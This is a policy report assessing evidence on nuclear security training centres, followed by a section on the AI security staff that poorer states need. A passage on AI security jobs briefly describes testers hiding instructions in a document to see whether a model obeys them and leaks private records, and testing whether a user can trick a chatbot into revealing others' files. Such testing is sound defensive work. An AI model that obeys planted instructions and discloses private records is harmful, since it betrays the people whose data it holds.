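These figures can't be used to rank the centres, because one is a count of events, another is a plan, and most are more than ten years old. They are also small compared with the about 100,000 people in Asia and the Middle East who, WINS estimated in 2013, had some responsibility for nuclear security. Salisbury and Hobbs conclude from the attendance figures that the centres were having a "real tangible impact", but attendance alone can't show that. Malaysia's numbers are the lowest of any centre that counted its trainees,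 but they may matter most for a poorer state, because the ten new trainers could teach others.

Pakistan's centre concentrates on technical training and also takes foreign trainees. In September 2018 it held a five-day course with the IAEA on how regulators should authorise security arrangements over the life of a nuclear facility. Dispatch News Desk's *International Training Course on Nuclear Security Concludes at PCENS* (2018) lists trainees from nine other countries, six of them African. The IAEA held a course at GCNEP two weeks before the Pakistani one and began another there the week after it. The IAEA can evidently work with both rivals, but none of GCNEP's event titles from these years mentions Pakistan.

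### Coordination in East Asia

The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean centres have met as a group since October 2012. Salisbury and Hobbs describe meetings every four months, held alongside the IAEA network's meetings, at which senior staff presented their work. The Japanese and South Korean centres, ISCN and INSA, cooperated most closely, and by 2017 they shared course schedules, lent each other lecturers and sent observers to each other's courses. China and South Korea had planned to exchange training materials.

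Salisbury and Hobbs warn that the centres stress their cooperation and may exaggerate it. Training courses often have foreign participants anyway, so one visitor from a neighbouring centre is weak evidence of a partnership. Political cooperation was weaker still. Some people had hoped the Asian centres would issue a joint statement at the 2012 summit in Seoul. Instead, a wider group of states made a general statement on training centres, which Japan signed but China and South Korea did not.

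The three countries found it easier to cooperate on nuclear safety than on nuclear security. Their chief safety regulators had met every year since 2008, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the governments agreed to work together on standards and emergency response. An accident in one country could spread radiation to the others, so all three gain from openness. Security is harder to discuss because it involves secrets, and governments tend to associate it with nuclear weapons. Territorial disputes and concern about China's rise added to the difficulty.

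Some analysts wanted the centres to take over part of the summits' role in making policy after 2016. Salisbury and Hobbs thought this unrealistic, since the centres had neither the mandate nor the capacity. They advised the centres to build a record in training and technical services first, and then to take on four kinds of work related to policy:

- **Research that governments can use**, such as comparisons of radiation detectors.
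- **More consistent standards**, starting with reviews of each other's courses. For reviews of security at actual sites, they thought that countries in different regions might find it easier to cooperate than neighbours would.
- **Greater openness**, including a shared record of who had trained whom and where the gaps were.
- **Closer ties with universities and think tanks**, which often know more about policy.

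Constantin and colleagues, writing for a 2017 workshop held by NTI and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, were more ambitious. They wanted China to join the cooperation between Japan and South Korea, and other regions to copy it. They suggested cyber security as a joint subject because it changes quickly and solutions are expensive. They also proposed joint research on spent fuel, which is so radioactive when it leaves a reactor that a thief could hardly handle it. The radiation weakens over the decades, so the fuel needs better protection the longer it is stored. Experiments on how a storage cask would withstand sabotage are expensive, and the three countries could share the cost.

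The United States was expected to bring the three centres together, because it had long worked with all of them. Its cooperation with the Chinese centre has since lapsed, so it is now poorly placed to do this, but the Asian group still meets.

There has been less progress on common standards. In 2015 there was no internationally recognised system for accrediting nuclear security training, although WINS had just launched a certification programme for individuals. Constantin and colleagues noted some interest in having the IAEA accredit the centres, but the IAEA's network still does not accredit them. A Malaysian regulator choosing between a course in Tokai and one in Daejeon therefore has to rely mostly on reputation and reports from colleagues who have been there.

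## Do the centres make nuclear material more secure?

None of the main published assessments shows that a support centre made a nuclear site harder to attack. The centres have trained thousands of people, and trainees tend to rate their courses highly. There is some evidence that trainees learn, but much less that they work differently afterwards. Auditors in the United States and the European Union found that two of the largest sponsors had not collected the information needed to judge results. The training has therefore not been shown either to work or to fail.

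### Four things to measure

Suppose a centre teaches customs officers to use a portal monitor. It can count the officers who attend and test what they have learned. Someone can later check whether they handle alarms correctly at their border post. The last measure is whether smugglers now find it harder to get material through. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next, since an officer may pass the test and return to a post where the monitor is broken.

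Trainers in many industries use a similar scheme called the Kirkpatrick model. *Applying the Kirkpatrick Model for Nuclear Security Training* (Battistella, 2016) lists the model's four levels as participants' reaction to the course, what they learn, how their behaviour changes, and what the organisation gains.

The IAEA has mostly counted activities and outputs rather than measured whether security has improved. For *Nuclear Security* (2019), the US audit agency GAO reviewed the IAEA's plans and reports and interviewed its staff, officials from 12 member states and 20 experts. The IAEA had 24 performance measures for its nuclear security programme. All but one were counts, such as the number of publications or of members in the support centre network, and none had a baseline or a target. One measure, the number of states that had strengthened their arrangements on the IAEA's advice, came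 close to measuring improvements in security, but it did not appear in any of the three IAEA reports for 2016 that GAO checked.

IAEA officials said they deliberately left out targets because each state is responsible for its own security and the agency's mandate is limited. GAO answered that many of the measures concerned the IAEA's own activities, for which it could easily set targets. GAO has the better argument because, although the IAEA cannot promise that a state will guard its reactor well, it can find out whether the instructors it trained are still teaching two years later.

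The IAEA has since improved. By 2022 it had set numerical targets for some of its work, and in May 2024 American officials gave GAO documents showing that the head of its nuclear security division was pushing for management by results. GAO now lists all five of its recommendations as implemented. Targets make the counts more useful, but the counts still measure only how many people were trained.

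### Early assessments of the centres

The assessments that people in the field cite most did not measure trainees. When Heyes conducted interviews for his 2012 study, many of the centres were new or unfinished, so he could judge only their plans. His interviewees said the centres had spent too little time on clear objectives, desired outcomes and ways of measuring success. Some wanted courses to end in an exam, which would give donors something to measure.

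*Sustaining International CBRN Centers of Excellence with a Focus on Nuclear Security* (Anderson and Frazar, 2013) reports on a two-day meeting about the same problem, held in London in September 2013. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The participants were American, British and EU officials and people from centres in Japan, Jordan and Morocco. They wanted indicators tied directly to reducing risk. They also saw a need for intermediate measures between a centre's daily work and that goal, and suggested customer satisfaction and staff turnover as signs of whether a centre would last. One point raised was that exams are less useful than realistic scenarios in which trainees can fail and learn from it. The meeting produced good questions but no data, and most participants ran or funded such centres.

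Writing at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Squassoni (2015) argued in *Managing Nuclear Security Risks Post-2016* that the centres could keep attention on nuclear security after the summits ended, because training and research continue long after a state has shipped its bomb material abroad. She also proposed a voluntary rating of countries' nuclear security, modelled on the scheme that rates environmentally friendly buildings. Her argument concerned the centres' potential, and she offered no evidence of what their courses had achieved.

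*Promoting Excellence and Demonstrated Competence for Nuclear Security Training* (Johnson, Battistella and Howsley, 2016) identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that there was no internationally accepted standard for how a centre should operate, and the IAEA's role allowed it to give guidance but not to set benchmarks of success. The paper proposed professional certification of the kind offered by WINS, the industry institute where all three authors worked.

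### Learning and conduct at work

One of the few attempts to measure learning comes from the Gulf Nuclear Energy Infrastructure Institute in Abu Dhabi, which taught a semester-long course on nuclear safety, security and safeguards. Between 2011 and 2016, 99 people completed it. *Evaluating the Educational Impact of the Gulf Nuclear Energy Infrastructure Institute* (Williams, Mohagheghi and colleagues, 2017) compared the students' weekly feedback forms from the first and last years and reviewed 45 final projects. The researchers came from Sandia and the university that hosts the institute, so they were evaluating their own course.

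Average scores on the forms ranged from 3.8 to 4.8 out of 5. Scores for the security topics mostly held steady or rose, while those for three other topics fell. The forms cannot show that the course successfully transferred knowledge, as the researchers concluded it had. Students rated, for example, whether the instructor was well prepared or enthusiastic, and they can enjoy a lecture without remembering much of it. The questions also changed between 2011 and 2016, which makes the comparison unreliable.

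The students' projects are better evidence. Early students mostly mapped out concepts, whereas some of those in 2016 collected their own data, including measurements of radioactivity in cucumbers grown in the Emirates. A 2015 project on the threat from drones to a nuclear power plant led to a journal article. But Williams and colleagues suggest that some scores fell because later students arrived with more expertise, which could also explain why their projects were better. In 2017 the institute was preparing a survey of former students, which could show whether they used the course in their jobs.

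WINS began such a survey in December 2015. According to Battistella, all the respondents thought its certification programme was relevant to the competence of security professionals, and most said it helped them do their jobs more efficiently. Assessments by their supervisors would be better evidence, because people who have earned a certificate have reason to value it, and those who found it useless may not have replied.

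South Korea's centre faces the same difficulty with its international course on computer security at nuclear sites. *Analysis of a Cybersecurity Training Curriculum and Suggestions for Improvement* (Seo et al.) proposes evaluating the course by reviewing its curriculum and surveying participants. Such a survey can improve a course, but it would still depend on trainees' opinions.

The American programme in Russia produced somewhat stronger evidence about practice at working sites. It provided new fences, cameras and accounting equipment, and trained site staff in modern methods of protecting and accounting for nuclear material. GAO found that the programme had made some progress in improving each site's ability to sustain its security systems. Training was only one part of this work, so its separate effect is unknown. The cooperation ended in late 2014.

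### The EU's regional centres

The EU set up its CBRN Centres of Excellence in 2010 to help countries outside the Union manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Despite the name, these centres are networks of officials. Each partner country appoints a coordinator and a team drawn from its ministries, and eight regional secretariats connect the countries. The EU pays for projects, many of which are training.

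The European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018) is the most thorough audit of any of these programmes. The auditors visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon, interviewed 15 project beneficiaries, and surveyed secretariats, national coordinators, EU delegations and contractors. They found the projects had delivered some or all of their planned outputs, such as courses, equipment and handbooks. Partner countries especially valued tabletop and field exercises and wanted more of them.

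The auditors found it "impossible" to assess whether any of this had made countries better prepared. The programme had no clear objectives and no relevant indicators of results. Outside experts had completed monitoring reports for only six of 60 projects. All the project evaluations were desk studies, and a third were incomplete because documents were missing. The final evaluations came an average of 19 months after the project's last report, often too late for their recommendations to be used.

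The auditors nevertheless concluded that the programme had "contributed to mitigating" the threats. That conclusion seems to rest on the institutions the programme helped to create. For example, most partner countries had formed a national team. Zambia had revised its law and created a national counter-terrorism centre. Georgia's government had adopted a plan with 118 measures, and a large donor from outside the EU promised to align its future help with the plan. A state without such laws, plans and institutions will struggle to use trained staff well, but these changes do not show that the staff were better trained.

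The most important finding for support centres is that only a handful of training activities and courses for instructors continued after project funding ended. Most projects were not part of a longer-term plan. Some taught methods that were too advanced for countries without basic equipment.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of CBRN risk mitigation interventions* (2025) covered eight projects from 2015 to 2023 and drew on 11 field missions and more than 75 interviews. It found that the projects had improved cooperation between agencies and produced operating procedures and guidance. The results lasted best where countries had built them into their own systems and budgets. Staff turnover, trouble maintaining equipment and the failure to add the training to regular curricula made them less durable. This is better evidence than the earlier desk studies provide, and some of it concerns how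 agencies work, but it still relies largely on interviews with people who took part in the projects.

### Whether sites resist attack better

American teams have sometimes inspected foreign sites that hold nuclear material supplied by the United States. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reports that on 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, the teams found that countries met international security guidelines about half the time. These inspections measured protection directly, but they had no connection with training. The teams also failed to return promptly to sites that fell short, so there is no reliable before-and-after comparison.

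Seizures of smuggled material are another possible measure. Officials in one country told GAO that detectors and training from an American programme had enabled them to intercept radioactive material 15 times since 2009, according to a Washington Free Beacon article on GAO's review. Officials in a second country said they had used American equipment to seize weapons-grade uranium. These cases are encouraging, but nobody knows how many shipments got through, and an increase in seizures can mean that smuggling has increased. GAO (2016) found that the programme could not measure progress towards its goals, partly because some of them were not measurable.

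The table shows what each assessment measured. "Partly" means that the evidence is indirect or comes from participants' own opinions.

| Assessment | People trained or courses held | Learning | Conduct at work | Security of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyes | No | No | No | No |
| Anderson and Frazar | No | No | No | No |
| Squassoni | No | No | No | No |
| Johnson and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
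| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Battistella | No | No | Partly | No |
| European Court of Auditors | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| European Commission | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| GAO, on US material abroad | No | No | No | Yes, but not linked to training |

The last column is nearly empty because attacks on nuclear sites are rare, which makes it hard to measure whether training reduces theft. Suppose that thieves try to steal from a given site once in 50 years on average and succeed half the time. Twenty such sites would together face about four attempts and two thefts in ten years. If training halved the thieves' chance of success, the expected number of thefts would fall from two to one, a difference that could easily be luck.

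Much of the evidence that exists is secret, because a state that published the results of its security tests would show attackers its weaknesses. Even GAO did not check the reliability of the IAEA's performance data, because information about member states is sensitive. The IAEA sends teams of foreign experts to review how countries protect their nuclear material, and by mid-2019 it had carried out 84 of these missions in 50 countries. Repeat missions could show whether protection had improved, but outsiders would need the host country's permission to use the findings.

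There is also no natural comparison group. States choose whether to build a centre, and those that do may already care more about security or have more money, so their sites might have improved anyway. A sponsor could create a comparison group from its waiting list. The European Court of Auditors found that countries waited an average of 19 months for a workshop to help them assess their needs or plan improvements. If a centre with a similar queue chose at random which border posts to train first, it could compare them with the posts still waiting. Inspectors could drive a harmless test source through posts in both groups and record how many officers responded correctly. This would measure how officers act at work without waiting for a real smuggling attempt.

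### Duplication and political motives

A common criticism is that sponsors pay for the same training several times. Heyes found that the IAEA, the European Commission and the United States had put more effort into setting up their own programmes than into coordinating them. Many countries in the EU's scheme were also targets of American programmes. The EU later repeated some introductory courses in several projects without reusing the teaching material, because its online portal had no inventory of what earlier projects had produced. The IAEA had a performance measure for duplicated activities but left it out of the reports that GAO examined.

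Some of this overlap is harmless. New officers need an introductory course every year, and a course in Arabic does not duplicate one in French, because different people take them. Writing the same material again is the avoidable waste. Sponsors also coordinate better than the critics' examples suggest. GAO reviewed 23 American programmes that help secure nuclear material and found that those doing similar work in the same countries generally coordinated, although a few had not clearly documented who was responsible for what.

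Critics also suspect that governments build centres for show. Heyes noted that officials rarely ask whether an existing institution could do the job, because improving one earns them little political credit. The United States put about $30 million towards the new centres in China and India, two nuclear-armed states with successful economies. At the London meeting, Nasser bin Nasser, representing a security institute in Jordan, asked whether the centres met a demand or others were creating the demand for them.

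The EU's scheme shows how political appeal can leave less help for each country. Between the two audits it grew from 43 partner countries to 58, while its average yearly budget fell from €22 million to €19 million, so the average per country fell from roughly €510,000 a year to €330,000. By June 2025 the scheme had 63 partner countries, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *EU CBRN CoE marks 15 years with forward-looking anniversary conference in Brussels* (2025). The auditors wanted the Commission to concentrate on the regions that posed the greatest risk to the EU, and criticised it for accepting projects on a first-come, first-served basis. A poor country far from Europe might prefer first-come, first-served to a system based on the EU's own security.

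A course can work whatever the donor's motive. China and India both hold material that a terrorist could use, so better protection there would benefit other countries even if the Americans also wanted influence. Political interest can also help keep a centre open. It does harm when a government treats opening a centre as proof of success, or when prestige projects take money from states with greater needs. Heyes proposed bringing in more donors, which would also help countries that cannot be seen to rely on the United States.

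### Staff turnover and yearly budgets

Those who have studied the subject seem to agree that trained people leave, but few have measured how many. The European Commission's 2025 summary lists turnover as an obstacle but gives no attrition rate, the share of trained staff who leave the work each year. A centre needs that figure to decide how many people to train. It is also one of the easiest to collect, since employers already know who has left.

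Trained staff who change jobs may still use what they learned. A border officer may apply it at customs headquarters, and a former regulator may end up running security at a hospital. A poorer state loses far more when its only two instructors take jobs abroad. The best protection is to make the training part of a police academy or university course, so that it does not depend on a few individuals. The London participants added, based on nuclear safety courses in Iran, that new instructors need continued mentoring after their own training.

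The centres' funding is just as uncertain. Britain's planned centre lost its funding after the change of government in 2010, which Heyes took as a warning that a centre is fragile until it has long-term funding and a record of good work. Three years later in London, Robin Grimes, the Foreign Office's chief scientist, gave a fuller explanation of what was apparently the same decision. He said that Britain was at too early a stage in reviving nuclear energy, and that the centre had neither a sufficient mandate nor enough money. He added that the work had still been useful because it drew attention to the country's needs. After a formal review, the government set up two bodies to coordinate nuclear matters across departments.

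The British case shows how quickly a new government can drop its predecessor's project. But Britain cancelled before it had a working centre, and it got some of the coordination it needed without one. Heyes also classed the plan with research and commercial centres, so it was not closely comparable to a support centre in Ghana or Malaysia. A poorer state that lost its funding after hiring instructors and buying detectors would suffer more.

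Centres that do open may depend on a single source of money. In 2013 Japan's centre received all its funding from one ministry, while Morocco's relied on both public money and foreign donors. The London participants favoured a mix, which protects a centre when one funder withdraws. But raising money from many sources takes work. The participants thought a centre might need a business manager, an accountant and people to write funding proposals, and these posts would take up much of the payroll at a small centre.

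Donors add to the problem when they fund projects but not the institutions that carry them out, as Squassoni noted of the EU. They can also leave without a plan. The United States intends to hand over some of its nuclear security work in Ukraine to local partners, but GAO found that American officials had not documented how they would do so. The officials said the war made planning difficult, and GAO replied that they could write a plan and revise it as conditions changed. The IAEA now pays for some nuclear security posts from its regular budget instead of voluntary contributions, which makes its help a little more dependable.

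### Certification and accreditation

Certification shows an employer that a person has met a standard, and accreditation shows that a course or centre has. Nuclear security has made more progress with certification. WINS proposed an international scheme in March 2012 and launched it two years later as the WINS Academy, according to *International Certification for Nuclear Security Professionals* (Johnson, 2016). The scheme began with people who manage security. The idea came from professions such as aviation security and information technology, where certificates were already common.

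Governments backed the scheme at the last Nuclear Security Summit. The *Joint Statement on Certified Training* (2016) gives states two ways to support competent managers: improving their own training through education, certification or other qualifications, and helping WINS develop its guides and courses. Six governments, including those of Canada, Norway and the United States, had set up the Academy with companies and foundations. It still operates, and WINS says it is independently audited and that industry experts review its programmes.

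Such a certificate is useful evidence of learning, because the holder has met a standard that the local centre did not set. It is weaker evidence of good work, since a manager can know the right procedure but lack the staff to follow it. Certification may also worsen turnover in poorer states. Howsley, Johnson and Battistella expected certified people to earn higher salaries and gain more responsibility. A regulator that cannot match those salaries may pay for an employee's certificate and then lose the employee.

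Accreditation of the centres themselves has moved more slowly, and rich countries have a similar gap. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry created a system for checking its training. An industry academy accredits 13 types of training programme, an industry institute audits them, and the NRC oversees the institute. In 2015 Squassoni pointed out that this system did not accredit security training, although the NRC required plants to provide it. The gap was not due to a lack of money, since the industry was spending more than $365 million a year on training of all kinds for 60,000 staff, or about $6,000 each.

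Centres can instead seek certification under general standards for training providers. Thailand's nuclear regulator did so with help from WINS, which began the project in January 2020. Auditors can certify a centre under these standards without knowing whether its lessons on nuclear security topics, such as sabotage, are good.

The British Foreign Office had made a more demanding proposal at the London meeting, for an international panel of peers that would regularly ask every centre the same broad questions. Anderson and Frazar record the objection that some newer centres might not be ready for this. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body that reviews power plants, deals with this problem by setting simple goals for new organisations and holding mature ones to stricter measures. A panel for support centres could do the same. It could ask a new centre how many of last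 year's trainees still do the job they trained for, and ask an established centre to let reviewers watch former trainees at work.

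## Which AI security staff do poorer states lack?

AI security staff protect model weights, AI data centres and deployed AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. Few poorer states are likely to need many specialists in guarding secret weights, but all of them need people who can secure the systems through which ministries, banks and hospitals use AI. Most of these jobs require ordinary cyber security skills and some new ones. Surveys suggest that employers in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa find such people hardest to hire, but the surveys record opinions, and none counts AI security staff.

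### The jobs

Much of the recent work on these jobs builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, mainly from government, the security industry and AI companies, and described 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Only five are specific to AI. The others include stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, which banks and arms makers already guard against.

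At a data centre that runs a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps secret), guards and technicians protect the building and its chips. At the third of RAND's five security levels, they search the premises for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month.

Engineers control who can access the weights and what those people can do with them. Even authorised researchers should work through software that stops them from copying the whole file. RAND gives the example of a server that sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take nearly 300 years, although a thief might need only part of it.

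Vetting staff check employees before they start and at intervals afterwards, because someone with legitimate access can get around many other defences. Colleagues can help if they know what to report. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information from their employers, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

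Analysts monitor the network for signs of intrusion, such as an unusually large flow of data out of the building. If they find an intrusion, incident responders work out how the attacker got in, close the gap and restore the system. Testers attack the model itself, for example by hiding instructions in a document to see whether the model obeys them and reveals private records.

RAND wrote its measures for companies and did not address the role of governments, so they do not include public inspectors or regulators. A state needs some of these staff too, because otherwise it has only the operator's word that the guards, engineers and analysts are doing their jobs.

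### What the security levels demand in people

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the measures from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | A qualified team, in-house or external, on call at all hours |
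| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | At least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | About 100 people or more |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The SL4 team, plus armed guards and specialists who hunt for unknown software flaws |

An organisation can reach SL2 by paying an outside firm to be on call, so SL2 is a realistic goal for a bank or ministry in a poorer state that can afford the contract. Keeping someone at a screen around the clock costs more, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five people per post once leave and sickness are included.

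SL3 requires experience as well as a certain team size. At least one member of the team must have dealt directly with state-level attackers, and the team as a whole should have worked at several leading organisations. At SL4, at least ten people need direct experience of such attackers, in both attack and defence. A country can train a network analyst from scratch, but this experience comes from years of work in intelligence agencies or at companies that states have attacked.

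Security also falls short outside poorer states. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no AI company met SL3 in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that closing the gaps would take large investments in people, facilities and technology.

For staff with direct access to model weights at SL4, RAND recommends a scheme similar to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons.

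*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) gives a more detailed plan for such screening. It is a draft set of requirements, written for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft sorts every position in a company into five tiers. Candidates for the top two tiers are interviewed, and so are their referees. People in the top tier also accept close monitoring at work and restrictions after they leave, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Only they may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

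Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough alone, because it can use only the records that the law lets it see. A host government may therefore have to help. A poorer state would then need a vetting service with reliable records, which a training centre cannot create, and the foreign company would have to trust that service. RAND warns that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A company in such a country may not want the government to help choose who guards its model.

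Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. The staffing figures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore rough judgements rather than measurements.

Two newer proposals could change the numbers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. Protecting it against capable states could require intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Such protection matters most where developers design models, because a data centre that only runs finished models may hold little of the know-how.

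*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes special hardware that would itself protect the weights. RAND had recommended a similar device, though in 2024 it knew of none that worked. If the hardware works, a host state would need to trust fewer people with access, but it would still need guards, technicians and inspectors.

### Three kinds of state

Which of these people a state needs depends mainly on what AI it has on its territory. Some states host large AI data centres, others have firms or universities that download and adapt models, and many only use AI services that run abroad. A large country may do all three, but each has different security needs.

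A company that serves customers from a large AI data centre abroad has to keep a copy of the model there. If the weights are secret, that copy needs the same protection as the one at headquarters, because a thief will choose the weaker site. The operator would employ most of the engineers and analysts and could bring some from other countries. A foreign company cannot fill the public jobs, though there may be few of them. The host state would have to provide police who can respond to an armed attack and inspectors who understand what they are inspecting, and do some of the vetting.

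A large data centre does not always hold secret model weights. If its customers run only downloadable models, the operator mainly has to protect the chips and the customers' data and keep the service running.

**States whose firms or universities adapt downloadable models.** RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has released it, since anyone can get another. A university in Nairobi or Lima that adapts such a model still needs to check that its copy is genuine, protect any private data it uses for the adaptation, and test the result. Safeguards against misuse are often part of the weights, so changing the weights can weaken those safeguards. An adapted version may also be worth protecting if, for example, a hospital has trained it on patient records.

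Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cyber security skills at six to seven months. Stealing a closed model that is already on the market therefore gives a thief a lead of only months over someone who downloads a free one. Stronger, unreleased models are worth far more to a thief, so a host state should ask whether its data centre will hold any.

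**States that only use AI services from abroad** have no weights to guard, but their data and decisions still depend on AI. If a tax office connects a foreign chatbot to its records, it needs people to decide which records the chatbot may read, manage the staff accounts, and test whether a taxpayer can trick the chatbot into revealing another person's file. They must also notice misuse and keep the office working when the service fails. The supplier may have tested the model thoroughly, but probably not with this tax office's records or in all the languages its taxpayers speak.

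| Job | Hosts closed weights | Adapts downloadable models | Uses services run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing data centres and chips | Yes, to a high standard | Yes, for its own servers | Only offices and devices |
| Controlling access to weights | Yes | Only for private adapted versions | No |
| Vetting insiders | Yes, intensively | Ordinary checks | Ordinary checks |
| Monitoring networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
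| Testing deployed models | Yes | Yes, after each adaptation | Yes, in local use |
| Responding to incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the supplier |
| Inspecting and regulating | Data centres and AI users | AI users | AI users and their contracts |

Secret model weights create special demands only in the state that hosts them, while monitoring, testing and incident response appear in every column of the table. A poorer state that trained people for these three jobs first could employ them whatever AI industry it later attracted.

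### More attacks in autumn 2026

These common jobs became more urgent in the autumn of 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap downloadable models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, though the total includes other attacks.

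The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. This is encouraging for poorer states, because people can learn good practice, but applying it requires enough staff to act quickly. RAND allows an IT team two weeks to install ordinary software updates at SL1, but requires critical updates on employees' devices within two days at SL3. An organisation with one overworked technician may meet the two-week deadline but miss the two-day one.

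Both reports come from rich countries with agencies that collect and publish such figures. A poorer state could report few attacks because nobody was monitoring the network.

### What the staffing surveys measure

The most useful recent comparison by region comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Between August and October 2025, the forum surveyed 804 people in 92 countries, most of them senior executives. It asked, among other things, whether their organisations had the people and skills to meet their current cyber security objectives. The forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026 Regional Analysis Middle East and North Africa* (2026) gives the answers for all seven regions.

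| Region | Missing critical people and skills |
|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 65% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 63% |
| North America | 48% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 47% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 44% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 43% |
| South Asia | 43% |

Only the first two figures fit the idea that poorer regions lack staff. North America has some of the world's largest security companies, yet its respondents were more likely to report a shortage than those in South Asia. This is probably because the question compares staff with objectives. An American bank with ambitious objectives can employ hundreds of specialists and still have too few to meet them, while a small firm elsewhere may be satisfied with two.

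The sample is also small, averaging about nine people per country. If 50 people answered for a region, chance could move the result by about 13 percentage points either way, even in a random sample. The 20-point gap between sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia may well be real, but the small differences lower in the table mean little. The forum groups countries by location, not income, so rich and poor states share a row.

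Differences within countries may matter as much as those between them. The World Economic Forum found that 46 percent of small organisations lacked cyber security skills, compared with 29 percent of large ones. In the public sector, 57 percent named a lack of expertise as a challenge. Specialists who manage identities and access were among the scarcest, and their skills are close to those needed to control access to model weights.

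Global estimates of the shortage of cyber security workers are weaker evidence, and they vary too widely to be a good basis for deciding how many people to train. The best known came from ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies cyber security professionals. According to ASIS, an association for the wider security profession, ISC2 put the world's cyber security workforce at 5.5 million in 2024 and the shortfall at 4.8 million. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that the World Economic Forum's previous survey put the shortfall at between 2.8 and 4.8 million.

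ISC2 calculated its workforce gap by asking people how many staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, then subtracting the number already at work. The result does not show that employers have vacancies or could pay anyone to fill them. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), based on a survey of 16,029 people, dropped the estimate because respondents now considered missing skills a bigger problem than missing people. A third said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. Training more people would not help these employers unless they also had money for salaries.

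Other surveys also report skills gaps. In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60 percent of about 1,000 respondents thought their teams lacked the right skills, and 27 percent of organisations linked breaches to such gaps. But SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certificates, so both gain if employers believe their staff need more of either.

Job advertisements, which show whom employers are trying to hire, have fallen in the United States. The recruitment company CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 cyber security postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) notes an especially large drop in senior posts. Organisations can say they need more people and still advertise fewer jobs, so a survey of needs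 should not be read as a count of vacancies. However, American advertisements show little about demand in Ghana or Peru, where employers may fill jobs without advertising online.

### No count of AI security staff

None of these sources gives the number of people who protect AI systems, worldwide or in any poorer state, and a reliable count may not exist. The closest figures are about skills. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 41 percent of respondents named AI as a pressing skills need, more than any other subject. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports a similar trend among employers. But "AI skills" can mean using an AI tool to sort security alerts rather than protecting a model from theft.

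Counting the AI security staff that poorer states lack would first require an agreed description of the jobs, which the profession is still writing. ISC2 (2026) announced in July 2026 that it had begun developing a certificate in AI security. In October it started a coalition to map careers in the field (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). Nuclear planners had an advantage because guards, inspectors and customs officers existed long before anyone proposed a support centre.

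A poorer state could list the organisations that hold model weights or use AI for important work, and ask each one who currently does the seven jobs. It does not have to wait for a world total to do this. An answer such as "nobody tests the chatbot" is more useful for planning than a regional percentage. The worksheets in the IAEA's guide to support centres could serve as a model.

### Pay

Money affects both hiring and retention. In ISC2's survey, 29 percent of respondents blamed skills shortages on a lack of budget to hire enough people. Another 10 percent said their organisations could find skilled people but not afford them, and 23 percent reported trouble keeping staff whose skills were in demand. Employers in poorer states face the same difficulties with less money.

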